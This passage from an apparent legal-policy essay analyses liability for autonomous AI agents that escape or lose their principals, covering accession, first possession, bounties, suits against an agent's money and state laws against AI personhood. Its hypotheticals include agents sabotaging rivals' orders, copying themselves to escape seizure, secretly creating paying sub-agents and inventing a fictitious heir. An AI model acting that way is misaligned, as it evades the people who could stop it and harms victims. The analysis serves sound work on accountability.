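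Any protection from liability after a report gives principals a reason to stage an escape. A dishonest trader could tell the registry that he had lost his agent, secretly keep control of it and have it collect $300,000 in deposits for bearings that don't exist. If reporting the escape ended his liability completely, he would owe nothing unless somebody proved that the escape was false, and hidden control is as hard to prove here as with a nominee.

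The law can make this harder by attaching conditions to the limit. To qualify, a principal would have to hand over its keys, credentials and logs, help the gatekeepers find the agent, and prove that the escape was real. It would also have to give up any claim to what the agent earned afterwards. Anyone who later received the agent's money would lose the protection, so the trader would lose it as soon as the deposits reached him. A principal that had abandoned its agent would not qualify, since it could have switched the agent off.

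Tracing payments does not help against sabotage. If the wholesaler staged an escape so that its agent could delete rivals' orders, it would receive no suspicious payment, only bearings it had ordered anyway. A limit is safer here than a cut-off, because the wholesaler would still risk $100,000 each time and would need to expect a larger benefit to try it. A principal that reports a second escape within a few years should get no limit. If the first escape was staged, the principal can't repeat the trick cheaply, and if both were real, it should probably not be running agents with access to money.

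## What happens to an agent and its money when no principal can be found?

Holding the last principal liable works only if a court can find that principal. Suppose the selling agent that took the wholesaler's $30,000 and never delivered the bearings is registered to a sole trader. She died two years ago with no known relatives, and whoever closed her affairs knew nothing about the agent. Three other buyers have each lost $30,000 in the same way, so the agent's debts come to $120,000. It holds $50,000 in stablecoin and is still taking orders. It is an ownerless agent, meaning a running agent that has no principal, or none that anyone can find.

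### How an agent loses its principal

Hu and Fangting point out that nothing on a blockchain distinguishes a wallet whose owner is dead from one whose owner is asleep, so an agent's wallet doesn't show that its principal has died. A principal who loses the wallet's keys loses control of it as completely as one who dies. A company acting as principal can dissolve, and a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that runs its affairs by online vote, can lose so many active members that it never reaches a quorum again.

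*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes three other ways an agent can end up without a traceable owner. An owner may lose track of an agent that carries no identifying information, much as people lose pets without tags. An agent may create another agent and leave no record of the connection. An owner may also deliberately hide their link to an agent to avoid taxes or liability.

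Some of these agents have a legal owner. In Britain, a dissolved company's property generally passes to the Crown, and American states take the property of people who die without heirs. The sole trader's $50,000 may therefore belong to a government that doesn't know the money exists. Somebody still controls a hidden agent and probably profits from it.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, but an ownerless agent can also run on money it already has. $50,000 would keep an agent running for more than five years without income if it cost $1 an hour, as one model developer has claimed. According to Hu and Fangting, an agent on a blockchain only freezes when its money runs out, and anyone can restart it by paying into its wallet.

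### Accession, first possession and bounties

Fagan wants every agent to have an owner, partly because an agent that nobody can trace pays no tax and can undercut competitors that pay it. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent created without being told to. Fagan disagrees and looks to property law to determine who owns such an agent.

If the agent is traceable, Fagan would give it to its creator under *accession*, a doctrine that assigns a new thing to whoever owns the thing it is most prominently connected to. For example, the owner of a cow owns its calf, and the owner of a deposit owns the interest. In Fagan's example, a company tells its AI to generate profit, and the AI secretly sets up a business around inventions the company doesn't know about. Accession would give that business to the company. Fagan concedes that the precedents fit imperfectly,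 since a calf needs its mother while an agent can operate far from its creator. He relies more on the economic argument that the company would invest less in its AI if it couldn't keep what the AI produced. He says courts could also hold the company strictly liable for the AI's acts, even if it could not have foreseen them.

If nobody can trace an agent's creator, Fagan mostly favours *first possession*, the rule under which a hunter who captures a wild elk owns it. The first party to take control of the agent would own it. For encrypted software, taking control means gaining decrypted access. He makes an exception for an agent on a server that only one firm uses. The firm would own the agent by accession, as a landowner owns bees that nest on their land, and could switch the server off. A cloud company that rents servers to the public would have no such claim, because it did nothing to attract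 the agent and doesn't control it.

People will capture an agent only if they stand to gain more than they spend. Suppose a specialist would have to spend $20,000 to take control of the selling agent. The $50,000 in its wallet makes that worthwhile. If the wallet held only $10,000, Fagan would have the government or a charity add a bounty of more than $10,000. He would also offer bounties on malicious agents, paid to whoever first shut one down or took custody of it. Such a bounty makes sense for society if ending the harm is worth more than the bounty plus the cost of running the scheme.

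Fagan sees no advantage in making the government the default owner. The government would have title but no control until somebody captured the agent, and its claim might discourage competitors from trying to capture it. This is a good argument about the software but a weaker one about the money. If the government owned the $50,000, a stablecoin issuer that can cancel coins and issue replacements could give it the money without anyone capturing the agent.

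There also has to be a way to establish that an agent has no owner. Fagan notes that cloud contracts and computer-crime statutes forbid the access that a capture would require, and that lawmakers could allow it. A broad exemption would be dangerous, because people would break into agents whose principals were merely slow to answer. It would be safer for the registry to publish a notice, wait perhaps 60 days for a principal to come forward, and only then license people to attempt a capture.

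### Old debts, false captures and sealed keys

Fagan wants the new owner to be able to bear the agent's liabilities and taxes, but he doesn't settle whether those include debts from before the capture. The answer determines whether the four buyers get anything and whether anyone attempts a capture. The figures below ignore any future profit from running the agent.

| What the captor owes on old debts | Captor's result | Each buyer receives |
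|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Gains $30,000 | $0 |
| All $120,000 | Would lose $90,000, so nobody tries | $0 |
| Whatever the agent holds, minus $20,000 in costs and a $5,000 reward | Gains $5,000 | $6,250 |
| Whatever the agent holds, with the state paying the costs and reward | Gains $5,000 | $12,500 |

The third rule is much like maritime salvage, in which someone who rescues a ship earns a reward out of the value saved but does not get the ship. The fourth rule is better for the buyers but costs the public $25,000. If the agent would otherwise take another $30,000 deposit every month, that cost is less than the losses from one more month of trading.

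First possession also creates an opportunity for fraud. A trader could hide his connection to an agent, let it cheat people, and then come forward as its captor. Because he already has the keys, he would win any race to capture it and spend nothing doing so. If captors didn't take on an agent's old debts, he would keep the $50,000 with a clean title, and any bounty would add to his profit. Fagan treats deliberate hiding as misconduct, but his scheme has no specific safeguard against this fraud.

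If old debts follow the agent's money, people lose most of what they could gain by abandoning an agent and then claiming it. Lawmakers could also reimburse only documented costs, hold back the reward for a year, and require captors to declare that they had no earlier connection with the agent. A captor who lied would be liable for everything the agent owed. These rules would not stop a trader from sending a friend to make the claim, so rewards should stay close to the cost of capture. Bounties should apply only to particular agents that have caused harm, since a general offer would pay people to release agents and then catch them.

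A careless owner might benefit from the rule too. Fagan notes that a captured wild animal that escapes stops belonging to its captor unless he recaptures it fairly soon, and he expects similar treatment for an agent that takes a long time to find. If losing ownership also ended liability, an owner whose agent had run up debts would have a reason not to look for it. The owner should remain liable for those debts after losing ownership.

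Some agents can't be captured. If secure hardware seals an agent's keys, as with Spore.fun, nobody can meet Fagan's test of decrypted access. The hardware's owner could switch it off, but the money would stay in the wallet unless an issuer could cancel and replace it. If an agent has copied itself, two people could each capture a copy and claim to be the owner, while a third copy kept trading.

### Suing the agent as if it were a ship

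*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* starts from an injured person's need for a defendant. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies assign for practical reasons and can separate, so an agent could be sued without having a vote or any claim to consciousness. The paper argues that requiring a human sponsor for every agent is not enough because sponsors die or hide, and those who remain may say they could not have foreseen what the agent did. It concludes that the law needs a default status for agents with no owner or guardian.

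The model is maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship itself because a ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. In an American court, the claimant files a complaint naming the ship as defendant, and a marshal seizes it in port. The owner can then contest the claim and usually recover the ship by posting a bond. If the owner stays away and the claim succeeds, the court sells the ship and pays the claimants from the proceeds. The buyer takes the ship free of its old debts, and the former owner gets anything left over.

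In the same way, the four buyers could sue the selling agent. The court would order the issuer to freeze the $50,000, publish a notice, and wait for someone to defend the claim. If nobody did, each buyer would get $12,500, minus a share of the costs. The threat of a sale can also expose a hidden owner. If the wallet held $500,000, the owner would have to identify himself to recover the $380,000 left after the buyers were paid.

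Claims against an agent are harder to enforce than claims against a ship. An agent never has to enter a port where a court can seize it. The court can't seize sealed keys either, and bitcoin has no issuer that it could order to freeze the money. Selling the software might raise little, since other copies may exist. There may also be nobody to contest a false claim, so a swindler could forge an invoice, sue the agent and collect its savings. The court should therefore appoint someone to examine the claims and pay the valid ones from the agent's money.

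Seizing the money may not stop the agent, especially if it has copied itself and obtained new credentials. The paper compares this to a "phoenix company", which a failed firm's owners set up to leave its debts behind. It suggests recording which agent created which, and putting the new agents of anyone under sanction on probation. Companies that supply AI models could also check a list of sanctioned agents before serving a customer. These checks are practical because few companies can afford to train the most capable models, but they would not cover an agent that runs an open model on a rented server.

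### A shield for whoever is hiding

Qu and colleagues warn that full personhood "risks becoming a liability shield". Suppose a dishonest trader releases an agent with $5,000 in its wallet and has it forward its takings to an anonymous address. When the buyers sue, the court declares the agent responsible and divides the $5,000 among them, while the trader keeps the forwarded money. Fagan similarly objects that an agent with legal personality could create untraceable agents and have them pay it in secret, so courts would face the same problem again.

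This is a strong objection to a status that replaces human liability, but not to one that adds to it. A law could let buyers who win a judgment against the agent's money still sue any liable human they find later, so the fallback status would not shield anyone the way an A-corp's limited liability does. This would fit Qu and colleagues' view that people who enable or profit from such an agent should stay liable.

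This may not require personhood. American prosecutors already bring forfeiture cases against property itself, including cryptocurrency, without a court having to decide that a wallet is a person. Lawmakers could let private claimants bring similar cases against an ownerless agent's money. That would give the buyers most of what the ship model offers and be easier to reconcile with laws that several American states have been passing.

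### State laws against AI personhood

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI legal personhood, consciousness or moral status. Legislators want to stop companies from blaming their software. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, and its sponsor spoke of companies shifting "accidents onto the AI". *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a law under which AI could not be considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability.

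The laws differ more than that count suggests. Idaho's 2022 statute provides that artificial intelligence, animals, the environment and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". The Regulatory Review treats North Dakota's 2023 law as another ban, but Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, explains that legislators removed the prohibition before passing the law, leaving only a general definition of "person". Tennessee also chose a definition. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records that a companion bill became law in April 2026, so "person" in the state's code excludes AI, software and machines. A claimant there could not sue an agent under a statute that allows suits against "persons", but legislators could still create a separate status for agents.

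Utah's ban is the most explicit of the enacted laws. Under the Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), no court, legislature or rule-making agency in the state may grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. The statute defines personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or other person. The ban would probably cover even a status that only let people sue an agent. Somebody might argue that such a status falls outside the definition because it imposes obligations without rights, but a defendant normally has at least the right to be heard.

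Legal theory doesn't settle the point either. Liebman explains that on the orthodox view, anything with legal rights or duties is a person, including an agent that people could sue. On the rival "bundle" view, a person has several features, so an agent that has only liability might not qualify. Liebman also notes that the law already treats ships as persons, although Utah's list includes inanimate objects. That conflict probably matters little in practice, because suits against ships belong in the federal courts.

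The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which was not law in its introduced version, would go further. It would void any attempt to hold an AI liable and bar AIs from owning property. An AI's assets would count as those of the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". The rule is sensible against someone who hides behind software, and it would help the buyers if they found the responsible person. But the bill has no provision for an agent whose responsible person is dead or unknown. A court might treat the $50,000 as an absent owner's property and let the buyers claim against it, or it might decide that the software's original developer now owned the money.

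The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, is challenging Utah's law. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional, and The Regulatory Review reported in June that the case was pending. None of the state laws has an expiry date. The Regulatory Review article recommends a ten-year limit, or a mandatory review if the science of AI minds changes substantially. People with claims against ownerless agents would benefit more from a simpler amendment to each statute, clarifying that refusing personhood to an agent does not prevent a court from seizing its money.

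### An invented standard for inheriting agents

Hu and Fangting's *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, presents a fictional technical standard for the Ethereum blockchain that would prevent agents from becoming ownerless. The standard is dated 20 February 2035 and appears on an imitation of Ethereum's official standards site. It requires every agent to have a human owner and a designated heir. When an official registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody does, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a community-governed commons.

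Hu and Fangting then attack their own design in a game of alternating moves, with help from language models. False reports of a death let thieves take a living person's agents. Automatic inheritance gives people a reason to kill the owner of a valuable agent. Each fix brings back institutions such as notaries and courts, which blockchains were meant to make unnecessary. In the last move, an agent arranges for a fictitious human to inherit it, which satisfies every rule even though no real person owns the agent.

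The standard is fictional, so the game is not evidence of how a real one would perform, and Hu and Fangting acknowledge that agents on an open blockchain could ignore the standard. But the game raises questions that a real registration law would have to answer, including who may certify a death and whether an heir can refuse the transfer. A law could avoid the worst incentives by leaving the transfer to an ordinary probate court. Principals could name a successor when they register an agent, and the successor would have to agree in advance. If the sole trader had done this, somebody might have switched off her agent before it took the wholesaler's money.

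### What the buyers get and whether the agent stops

The approaches differ in whether they mainly recover money or control the software. All the figures are for an agent that still holds $50,000 and owes $120,000.

| Approach | What each buyer can recover | Whether the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Accession | The full $30,000, if the creator is found, liable and able to pay | Only if the creator can still control it |
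| First possession | Nothing, or $6,250 if old debts follow the money | The new owner can stop it, but may prefer to run it |
| State bounty | $12,500, if the state pays the captor's costs and old debts follow the money | Yes, if somebody can shut down every copy |
| Suit against the agent's money | $12,500, minus legal costs | Only if it then can't pay to keep running |
| Named successor | $12,500 from the wallet, and more if the successor agreed to cover debts | Yes, if the successor has working access |

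None of these approaches gives the buyers anything if the agent has sealed keys, holds its money in bitcoin and has a principal nobody can find. The hosting firm might still stop the agent, but only a common fund would compensate its victims.

If an issuer can freeze the agent's money, a lawsuit should come first, because the agent could spend the money at any time and a suit doesn't depend on capturing the software. The state could then offer a bounty for shutting the agent down. Because the wallet would already be frozen, the captor would have to get payment from the state, leaving the full $50,000, minus legal costs, for the buyers.
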